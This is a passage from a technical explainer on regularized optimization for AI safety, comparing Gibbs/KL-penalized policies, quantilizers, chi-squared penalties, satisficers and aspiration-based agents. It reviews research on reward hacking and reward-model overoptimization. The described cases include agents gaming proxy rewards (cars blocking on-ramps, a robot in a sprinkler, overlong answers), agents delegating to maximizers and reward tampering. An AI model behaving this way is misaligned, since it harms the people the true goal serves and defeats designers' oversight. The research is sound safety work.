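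Eysenbach and Levine tested the idea by changing tasks after training. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy, trained with SAC, had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while a deterministic policy trained with a standard algorithm, TD3, almost always hit it. In another task, the robot had to put a peg in a hole, and a search program looked for the worst place to move the hole. Both kinds of policy nearly always succeeded when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and neither worked when it moved farther.

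The test of robustness to reward errors is less informative. The adversary's reward was r − ln π, where π is the policy's probability of the action taken. The average of this reward is the maximum-entropy objective, so the method trained to maximize that objective predictably scored best.

### Tasks that need precision

Randomness is harmful when only a narrow range of actions works. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent twice picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point.

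A reward maximizer goes to the good state and picks a number in the narrow window. An agent with an entropy bonus could do the same and would almost never miss. But the window is a tenth as wide as the full range, so aiming for it lowers the agent's entropy by ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which is worth 2.30 points at β = 1. The good state's reward is only 2 points higher than the bad state's, so the agent prefers the bad state.

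The exact optimum goes to the bad state only about 57% of the time, and it would favor the good state if β fell below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. SAC did worse in practice because its policy was a single bell curve, which settled in the middle of the wrong half. Always taking the curve's central action would have sent the agent to the bad state. PPO, which had no entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

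A KL penalty toward a uniform base fails in the same way. Both states offer the same range of numbers, so the penalty only subtracts the same constant from both values. A competent base would fix this. If it hit the window 90% of the time, the good state would be worth about 0.9 and the bad state −1. A KL penalty therefore removes the preference for states with more actions, but still favours states where the base does well without much correction.

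Zhang and colleagues prove that designers can build such traps into any Markov decision process with continuous actions. Adding intermediate states can make the maximum-entropy optimum as bad as the worst policy in the original problem without changing the reward-maximizing policy. Losses this large are possible because a window of continuous actions can be arbitrarily narrow. With n discrete actions per step, the maximum-entropy optimum loses at most β ln n of reward per step on average, or 0.23 points for ten actions at β = 0.1.

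The team also compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. SAC could fly the quadrotor when the team simplified the dynamics, but always failed when it had to control all four rotors separately.

SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so these results alone don't show that entropy caused the failures. A closer test trained a second estimate of each action's value, without entropy, on the data SAC had collected in the vehicle task. When the vehicle was about to leave the path, this estimate favoured braking and steering back, as PPO did, while SAC steered farther away. Modifying SAC to use the second estimate wherever it differed greatly from the original mostly corrected SAC's behaviour in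 the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Automatically tuning a single entropy weight for all states helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still didn't beat PPO in them.

Entropy can also keep an agent from getting stuck. In the wall task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight toward the goal earned immediate reward, while SAC explored more widely and found a way around. But Eysenbach and Levine found that policies became robust only at relatively large entropy weights. A larger weight also makes an agent more likely to choose a wide range of mediocre actions over a narrow range of good ones.

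## How does a Gibbs policy compare with quantilizers and other mild optimizers?

A Gibbs policy meets only some of the requirements for mild optimization. Quantilizers give a stronger guarantee against rare disasters than Gibbs policies do, even though they usually give some actions zero probability.

### What mild optimization asks for

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than working to "max out the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". The same restraint should apply to everything else the agent measures. If the designer adds a penalty for side effects, a mild agent accepts side effects that are low enough, while an agent that pushes them as close to zero as possible might do something drastic to get there.

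A mild agent should also prefer acting mildly to building a maximizer. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Handing the job to a maximizer meets that threshold, so the satisficer accepts it. Arbital calls such an agent reflectively consistent, because it approves of its own way of deciding, but not reflectively stable, because it approves of other ways too. According to the same entry, a mild agent should also have a stable setting that controls how mild it is.

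A Gibbs policy does well at ignoring tiny gains, but only those much smaller than β. In the cauldron story, raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to the score. At β = 0.1, this gain makes a plan only 0.9% more likely relative to one without it. At β = 0.0001, it makes the plan about 8,100 times as likely.

Training a model to approximate a Gibbs policy usually involves less mild optimization than the policy itself. Developers usually train by maximizing the penalized objective, which favors policies that exploit errors in the divergence estimate. Methods that only sample from a fixed base distribution and select among the samples avoid this problem.

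Whether a Gibbs policy builds a maximizer also depends on β. Suppose ordinary plans earn 0.5, while a plan to build a maximizer earns 1 and has a base probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.1, the policy chooses that plan about once in 7 million decisions. At β = 0.02, it does so 98.6% of the time. The decision to build the maximizer adds ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats, to the divergence, but the maximizer's later actions add nothing, however much they differ from what the base policy would do.

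### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work, which she presented in 2016 as *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A quantilizer ranks the options by expected reward, keeps the best ones until they hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to the base. Ignoring ties,

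p(x) = p0(x)/q if x is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

If q is 1, the quantilizer copies the base. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

The shop's chatbot offered refunds 1% of the time, vouchers 49% and refusals 50%, and customers liked refunds best. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the best 10% of this base distribution, which contains all of the 1% for refunds and 9 of the 49 percentage points for vouchers. It therefore offers a refund 10% of the time and a voucher 90% of the time. When several options tie at the cut-off, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, as defined in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

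This quantilizer never refuses, so its policy is on a side of the triangle. Its safety comes from a limit on how far any option's probability can rise. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

p(x) ≤ p0(x)/q

Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designer never thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up the options gives

Σ p(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p0(x) c(x)

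A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore has an expected cost at most 100 times that of the base. The designer can rely on this bound without knowing the cost function, as long as they know that its average under the base is small.

Conversely, suppose a policy meets this limit for every non-negative cost. The limit then holds when one option has a cost of 1 and all the others have a cost of 0, so the policy can raise any single option's probability by a factor of at most 1/q. Under that restriction, a policy maximizes expected reward by raising the probabilities of the best options by the full factor until the total reaches 1. The quantilizer does this, so no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected reward.

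A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the options, so doubling every reward or raising positive rewards to the eighth power doesn't change its policy. This makes q easier to interpret than β, whose effect depends on the scale of the reward. Heavy-tailed rewards are also less of a problem for a quantilizer. In the earlier example, where the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average reward of about 7. Its divergence from the base is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and other policies within that divergence can have arbitrarily high average rewards.

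Quantilizers and Gibbs policies produce very different extremes, but they treat unscored features in much the same way. Both multiply the base distribution by a function of the reward (apart from any split at the quantilizer's cut-off, which also follows the base), so they shift only the features that vary with the reward.

In the van example, parcels and hard stops had a correlation of 0.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises parcels by an average of 2.67 standard deviations and hard stops by 1.6. A Gibbs policy with the same divergence of 4.6 nats raises them by 3.03 and 1.82. The two policies differ much more in how often they produce extreme days. Human drivers deliver more than 80 parcels about once in a billion days, the quantilizer once in 10 million, and the Gibbs policy once in 660.

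### The rare disaster

The density ratio of a Gibbs policy is exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and no single bound on it holds for every reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the ratio can't exceed e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

Suppose one disastrous option has a base probability of one in a million. The reward mistakenly scores it 1 and scores everything else 0.

| Policy | Probability of the disaster |
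|---|---|
| Base | 0.0001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Gibbs, β = 0.2 | 0.015% |
| Gibbs, β = 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Gibbs, β = 0.05 | 99.8% |

The quantilizer's probability of picking the disaster would be the same even if the disaster scored a billion. The Gibbs policy at β = 0.2 looks almost as safe, but lowering β to 0.05 makes the disaster nearly certain. A quantilizer can also fail if q is too low. It picks the disaster 1% of the time at q = 0.0001 and every time at q = 0.000001.

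This example is unfavorable to the Gibbs policy because only the disaster earns any reward. Suppose instead that 1% of the options are useful and score 0.9. The Gibbs policy then picks the disaster only 0.03% of the time at β = 0.1 and 0.07% at β = 0.05, because useful options take most of the probability. At β = 0.01, it picks the disaster 69% of the time. The quantilizer still picks the disaster 0.01% of the time and otherwise picks a useful option. The risk under a Gibbs policy therefore depends on how well the ordinary options score, which the designer may not know in advance.

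*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar problem, in which the observed reward is wrong in some states. Its quantilizing agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 990 states have an observed and true reward of 0.9, while 10 corrupt states have an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A maximizer goes to a corrupt state and gets nothing. A quantilizing agent with a threshold below 0.9 chooses among all 1,000 states and gets 0.891 on average. A Gibbs policy with a uniform base over the same states averages 0.876 at β = 0.1 but only 0.004 at β = 0.01.

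The protection depends on having many honest states above the threshold. The paper acknowledges that an agent that tampers with its reward might see much more reward than any normal state provides. If the threshold were so high that only tampered states passed it, choosing among them at random wouldn't help.

### Drawing from a quantilizer

If q isn't too small, a designer can run a quantilizer by sampling. For q = 0.01, the program can draw 10,000 options from the base, rank them, and pick one at random from the best 100. The guarantee holds exactly, even though the sample is finite. An option x appears 10,000 × p0(x) times in the sample on average, and the program picks each copy with a probability of at most 1/100, so it picks x with a probability of at most 100 × p0(x).

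Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit on its density ratio as the quantilizer, but it raises the average of a Gaussian reward by only 2.51 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. Drawing more samples makes best-of-n optimize the reward harder, but it only makes a quantilizer with a fixed q more accurate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly separates the number of samples, N, from a regularization parameter, M. It starts from the observation that outputs unlikely under the base are more open to reward hacking, meaning high scores for outputs that are actually bad. With this separation, the method's performance no longer gets worse as N grows.

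Sampling becomes impractical when q is one in a billion, and training a network to act as a quantilizer is harder than training it with a KL penalty. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training a quantilizer an open problem. The forum page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as "more of a theoretical tool" than something practical to build.

### From Gibbs policies to quantilizers

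Taylor also described a family of penalties that connects the two designs. The optimizer maximizes expected reward minus a weight γ times the Rényi divergence D_α, which depends on the base's average of (p/p0)^α. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL and the optimum is the Gibbs policy. As α grows without limit, the largest ratio dominates the average, and the divergence becomes

D_∞(p‖p0) = ln( max p(x)/p0(x) )

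When the penalty depends only on the maximum ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base distribution's, the optimal policy is a quantilizer. For any given maximum ratio, the policy earns the most reward by giving the highest-reward actions as much probability as that ratio allows.

The value of q depends on γ, the base and the rewards. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base, the best fraction q has an average reward of 1 − q/2, and the penalized objective is

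1 − q/2 + γ ln q

This is highest at q = 2γ, so a weight of 0.05 gives q = 0.1.

Letting the optimizer choose q can be dangerous. In the rare-disaster example, a quantilizer with maximum ratio M = 1/q has an expected reward of M millionths of a point and a penalty of γ ln M. The reward minus the penalty is highest either at M = 1, where the policy copies the base, or at M = one million, where it always picks the disaster. The optimum jumps from the first to the second when γ falls below about 0.072. A designer who wants the quantilizer's guarantee must therefore fix q in advance, which is the same as capping D_∞ at ln(1/q).

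With a cap, the order of the divergence makes a large difference. Let ε be the base probability of an event and a its probability under the new policy. The event alone contributes at least ε(a/ε)^α to the average of (p/p0)^α, so a cap of K nats gives, for any α above 1,

a ≤ ( ε e^K )^((α − 1)/α)

For an event with a base probability of one in a million and a cap of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the limits are:

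| Order α | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 38% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.025% |
| ∞ (quantilizer) | 0.01% |

The figure for KL comes from the exact inequality for rare events, because the formula above gives no useful limit when α is 1.

The chi-squared penalty belongs at order 2. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared density ratio minus 1:

χ²(p‖p0) = E_p0[ (p/p0)² ] − 1 = exp( D₂(p‖p0) ) − 1

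Capping one therefore caps the other. They behave differently as penalties, because chi-squared grows exponentially with D₂. If the optimizer maximizes expected reward minus (β/2)χ², the density ratio rises linearly with reward above a threshold, as it does under a cap on D₂. With this penalty, the slope is 1/β. For the rare disaster, the ratio is about 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy picks the disaster 21 times in a million, whereas the Gibbs policy picks it almost every time.

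The two βs measure different things, so a fairer comparison gives every policy the same guarantee. Suppose the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and wants no option to become more than 100 times as likely. For a chi-squared penalty the ratio never exceeds 1 + 1/β, so β can be as low as 1/99. For a Gibbs policy it never exceeds e^(1/β), so β must be at least 1/ln 100. If 1% of the options then turn out to earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the policies succeed this often:

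| Policy | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 100% |
| Chi-squared | β = 0.0101 | 99% |
| Gibbs | β = 0.217 | 50% |

The chi-squared policy gives up very little reward for its guarantee, while the Gibbs policy gives up half. A developer can also train a network with a chi-squared penalty in much the same way as with a KL penalty. But the penalty still has to be estimated from samples, and squaring the density ratio gives a rare reply with an enormous ratio even more influence on the estimate.

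### Each penalty as an adversary

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) treats a regularized agent as playing a game against an imagined adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then lowers some rewards, within limits set by the penalty. The regularized optimum is the policy with the best result after the adversary's move.

For a KL penalty, the adversary subtracts an amount d(x) from each reward, subject to the same condition on the average of exp(d/β) that Eysenbach and Levine used. Brekelmans and colleagues derive its worst choice for any policy:

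d(x) = β ln( p(x)/p0(x) )

The adversary lowers rewards most for the options whose probability has risen most, and must raise them for options whose probability has fallen. At the Gibbs optimum, every option has the same reward after these changes. For the chatbot at β = 1, the adversary lowers the refund's rating by 0.519 and the voucher's by 0.319, and raises the refusal's by 0.481. All three replies then score 0.481, which is β ln Z, so the chatbot has no reason to shift its probabilities. This indifference is a standard feature of a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. When a penalty lets some options fall to zero probability, the indifference holds only for the options still in use.

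In a small grid world, an agent earned 5 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. With a strong regularization penalty, the imagined adversary cut the reward for moving toward the goal and raised the reward for moving toward the water. With a weak regularization penalty, the adversary could change the rewards only a little, and the agent behaved almost deterministically.

Brekelmans and colleagues also correct an odd conclusion from earlier work. Plots by Eysenbach and Levine seemed to show that an entropy-regularized policy had no guarantee for the reward it was trained on, and that stronger regularization could make it less robust. This happens because the entropy bonus raises the policy's score above its average reward, and no policy can guarantee more than it actually earns. Penalizing KL divergence from the uniform distribution gives the same optimum but lowers the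 score instead, so the guarantee covers the original reward and widens as β rises.

A quantilizer faces a different adversary, who can impose any non-negative cost whose average under the base is at most k. Spending the whole allowance on the options whose probability has risen most costs the policy k times its largest density ratio. The quantilizer therefore keeps at least its expected reward minus k/q. This also suggests how to choose q. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value is

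1 − q/2 − k/q

which is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1, and it guarantees 0.9.

The amount by which the reward can overrate an option grows with the logarithm of the option's rarity under a KL penalty, with its square root under a cap on chi-squared, and in direct proportion under a quantilizer. For an option that the base picks one time in a million, a KL penalty at β = 0.1 allows for an error of 1.4 points. A cap on chi-squared suits errors whose mean square under the base is limited, and if their root mean square is 0.1, the error on that option can be as large as 100 points. A quantilizer set for an average error of 0.01 under the base allows for an error of 10,000 points.

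Almost any sensible penalty is the best response to some adversary, so the case for a particular penalty depends on whether its adversary's limits resemble the mistakes a designer is likely to make. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that a Gibbs policy favors the wrong one of two options only when the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. A KL penalty may be enough if such mistakes are small and spread over ordinary options. But if the reward omits a catastrophe, the error at one option can be enormous, and the quantilizer's adversary is the better model of the designer's mistakes.

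### Where quantilizers are weak

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what the base already does. In the earlier example of an investment program, one fund in a thousand was a fraud, and frauds reported much higher returns. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose a fraud about 10% of the time, which is the most its guarantee allows. With q = 0.001, it would do so about 90% of the time. The same problem arises with delegation. If 1% of the base's plans hand the problem to a powerful optimizer, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always delegates. MIRI therefore claims only that a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base.

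Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, defends the assumption that the base does little unscored harm, arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible if the base closely imitates a careful person, but less plausible if it also imitates frauds, who may be in the data even though nobody would choose them as teachers.

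Ordinary actions can also have large effects that cancel out. Suppose that, through consequences people can't foresee, half of them do 1,000 points of unscored good and half do 1,000 points of harm. The base distribution does no harm on balance, but its average harm is 500 points if the good is not counted. If the highest-scoring 1% of actions are mostly harmful, a quantilizer that samples from them will mostly do harm, without the good that offset it in the base. The guarantee still holds, but it limits expected harm only to a multiple of 500, which is too high to be useful.

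A uniform base distribution doesn't help, because it treats strange options as normal and, as Turner and Tadepalli showed, doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open.

**Tasks the base rarely solves.** Taylor's example is a Sudoku puzzle that a person and an AI can both solve, though the AI can't use the person's method. Suppose the AI builds its base by imitating how the person fills in the grid, and this base succeeds one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then succeeds at most once in 10 million attempts. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about one in a billion, but then its guarantee allows costs a billion times those of the base.

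A Gibbs policy at β = 0.04 solves the Sudoku puzzle 98.6% of the time if a correct grid earns 1 and all others earn 0. But there is little assurance that it solves it as a person would. The formula treats a correct grid the same as an equally rare disaster that mistakenly earns the same reward. A designer would have to change the base or the reward to let the policy find the grid while ruling out the disaster.

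A base distribution that captured the person's method as well as the finished grids would help, because correct solutions might then be common enough for a moderate q to suffice. MIRI's summary also mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization, which aims for low impact in a chosen domain and allows larger effects elsewhere.

Ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose an agent twice picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that many points, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that quantilizes each choice separately picks two numbers above 0.875 and earns 1.875 points on average. Each pair it can pick is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, so its expected harm can be up to 64 times the base's. If it quantilizes the pair instead, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. This lowers the bound on expected harm to 8 times the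 base's, but also lowers the average total to 1.67 points.

If the costs of the two choices simply add up, choosing separately is safe, because each choice's expected cost is at most 8 times what it is under the base, and so is the total. But some harm comes only from the combination. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs them as code. After a million trades, the record could be a dangerous program. Each trade has a base probability of one half, so no trade becomes more than twice as likely, yet the base would almost never produce the complete sequence.

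Applying the guarantee to whole plans deals with this problem but leaves little room for improvement at each step. To keep a total factor of 100 over 100 separate choices, a quantilizer would need q = 0.955 for each, so it could discard only the worst 4.5% of actions each time.

Repeated quantilizing, with each policy serving as the base for the next, also weakens the guarantee. Three rounds at q = 0.1 amount to one round at q = 0.001, just as repeated KL training amounts to one round at a lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this KL rule with real training. After 1,200 steps, runs that reset the reference reached proxy rewards roughly in the range of runs without resets, but their true reward was significantly higher than that of a single run. The paper calls this surprising and suggests that the explanation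 lies in how training proceeds, since the rule describes only where training would end.

Yudkowsky writes that a quantilizer would seem to aim for something short of a good long-run outcome if such outcomes are very unlikely under the status quo. This is the Sudoku problem on a larger scale. It matters less for an AI with one limited task, the use Taylor's title suggests, than for one expected to secure a good future by itself. Yudkowsky still credits quantilizers with the property he considers most important: a satisficer would find it just as acceptable to rewrite itself as a maximizer, but a quantilizer would not. He calls the design incremental progress toward stability, though it doesn't guarantee that an agent's successors will be mild.

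### Satisficers, soft optimizers and aspirations

A plain satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold. The rule doesn't determine which one it takes, so unscored features can have any value found among the acceptable options. Sampling those options in proportion to their probability under a base distribution removes that freedom and gives a quantilizer whose q is the base's chance of clearing the threshold. If the base is human behavior and people clear the threshold 10% of the time, expected harm is at most ten times the base's. If they clear it one time in a million, the limit is a million times the base's, so an ambitious threshold can make the agent dangerous even though it never maximizes.

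Jeremy Gillen's soft optimization (2023) bases the amount of optimization on how reliable the agent's knowledge of people's values is. The agent has a range of guesses about the true utility function and a limit on their average error for ordinary plans. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with this knowledge. This policy is often a quantilizer, and in some of Gillen's simulated examples it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain.

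Soft optimization protects an unscored feature if unusual values of that feature make the agent less certain about a plan. Gillen argues that this uncertainty is easier to learn than human values, since the agent might only need to become less certain as a plan leads further from familiar situations. The protection fails if the agent is confident and wrong. Gillen also concedes that a quantilizer might create a maximizing successor, and suggests a separate penalty on gaining power.

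In 2023, Jobst Heitzig started a project that the forum page *Mild optimization* lists as "AI that satisfies without overdoing it". In the aspiration-based designs that followed, an agent tries to bring an expected total into a chosen range, such as between 90 and 110 paperclips on average. At each step, it works out the lowest and highest totals that each action could still lead to, and picks actions that keep the target within reach.

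Many policies usually meet such a target, and the designer chooses among them using explicit safety criteria, such as limits on the agent's power or on disruption to its surroundings. Heitzig's group prefers such criteria to relying on randomness alone. A feature that the target leaves out is then protected only if one of these criteria covers it, because a plan that makes 100 paperclips and wrecks the workshop meets the target as well as a plan that leaves the workshop intact.

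## What happens when regularized policies are trained on a wrong reward?

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents are still mostly theoretical, but researchers have trained many systems with KL penalties on rewards they knew to be wrong. They measure the damage with a second reward, which they treat as the true one and don't use in training.

### Rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the large model.

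As the proxy reward rose, the true reward rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the second stage overoptimization, meaning that further gains in the proxy lower the true reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in true reward closely followed

d (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

d (a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

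where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero e times as far out. If the true reward peaks at 10 nats, it is therefore back at its starting level at 40 nats with best-of-n sampling and at about 74 nats with reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then successfully tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

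Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher true reward. A larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less than a smaller one, but true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement-learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the penalized models earned more proxy reward at a given divergence but no measurable extra true reward. The higher proxy reward fits the theory, because a Gibbs policy earns the most proxy reward possible for its divergence, but the extra reward came from the proxy's errors. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected true reward the way stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

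They mention length as the feature that runs out of control. In similar experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to always score longer answers higher, which its designers never intended.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that win rates follow the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimization continued and may have worsened. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on length. A small budget may therefore favour simple features that can be changed with little divergence.

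### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The definition therefore excludes cases where the reward never resembled the goal, such as its exact opposite, and cases where the optimized policy improves on the base policy by less than hoped.

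One of their tests is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the team optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

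Let P and T be the rises in average proxy and true reward over the base, each measured in standard deviations under the base. The main theorem gives a lower bound on T:

T ≥ ( P − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ) / ρ

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the base. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action.

We can derive the bound by writing the proxy, in standard units, as ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. The error therefore contributes at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) to the proxy's rise, and the rest must come from the true reward.

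For example, suppose ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 4, so that the proxy can rise by at most 2 standard deviations. Error can account for at most 1.2 of those. If the proxy rises by 1.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.75. If the proxy rises by only 1, the true reward might have fallen by as much as 0.25. With ρ = 0.3, error could account for up to 1.91, so even a rise of 1.8 would not guarantee that the true reward had risen.

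The error can depend on the true reward, and it can be heavy-tailed as long as its variance is finite, which a KL-based bound wouldn't allow. But the designer has to estimate ρ by measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the base's behaviour. The policy must also avoid any state or action that the base never reaches.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

The theorem uses the states a policy visits, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. Suppose a human driver on a ramp has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping each second and, once stopped, stays stopped. A program has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping each second but otherwise drives exactly as people do. Over 1,000 seconds, people spend about 0.5% of the time stopped, and the program about 90%.

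In each second before the program stops, its choice of action diverges from the human's by about 0.059 nats. Afterwards the divergence is zero, because a stopped human would also stay stopped. The average over the whole run is 0.006 nats per second. The KL divergence between the shares of time each spends moving and stopped is about 4.4 nats, and the χ² divergence is about 162. A penalty on visited states would therefore be far more sensitive to the blocked ramp than a penalty on actions.

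Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward was patient health, but the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. One policy chose doses only slightly lower than the base policy's, yet typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. The team also proves that almost none of the possible penalties on actions can give a general lower bound on true reward like the one they derive.

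They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. In the pandemic simulation, a program set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost. For the language model, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a larger one the true reward. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered.

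The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight tested. Higher numbers are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
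| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented nearly all of this damage, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it left true reward at about the base policy's level. In the glucose task, penalizing visits closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best method was a KL penalty on visited states alone, which scored −10.24 and closed only about a fifth of the gap.

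The choice between KL and chi-squared usually mattered less than the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing visits. In the glucose task, moving the KL penalty from actions to visits added 24.5 points, and switching to chi-squared added another 1.3. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. The difference was large only in the tomato task. Chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, which helps because a designer who can't measure true reward can't easily find the best weight.

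When a language model answers a single prompt, the whole answer is one action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. Penalizing the states a policy visits is harder, because the developer must train a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and that network can make mistakes.

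### When the base is an imitator

These penalties are only as good as the base policy, which for a language model is usually an imitation of people. An imitator can give some probability to actions people never take, as in the example of the van and the pavement. Training does little to prevent this, because it reduces KL(human‖imitator), and a 0.1% chance of such an action adds only 0.001 nats to it. But KL(policy‖human) is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes the action, however close that policy stays to the imitator.

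Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that applies Bayes's rule to every computable hypothesis about how a person acts, starting with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose its data come from a town where it has never snowed. The hypotheses "drive like this person" and "drive like this person until it snows, then maximize reward" both fit the data perfectly, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer. Each extra bit halves the weight. Once it snows, a policy that follows the second hypothesis has a total divergence from the imitator of at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for each extra bit.

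Their theorem applies this reasoning to any event that has never happened before. After such an event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with limited total divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the reward and the event and search for a good plan. It doesn't depend on how careful the human was or how long the policy keeps acting.

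If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far more than a developer would normally allow for one answer. But a cap of 0.01 nats per token would add up to that much after about 70,000 tokens, so the theorem is most worrying for agents that act for a long time.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, so does the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened, but more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

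### A teacher who says nothing

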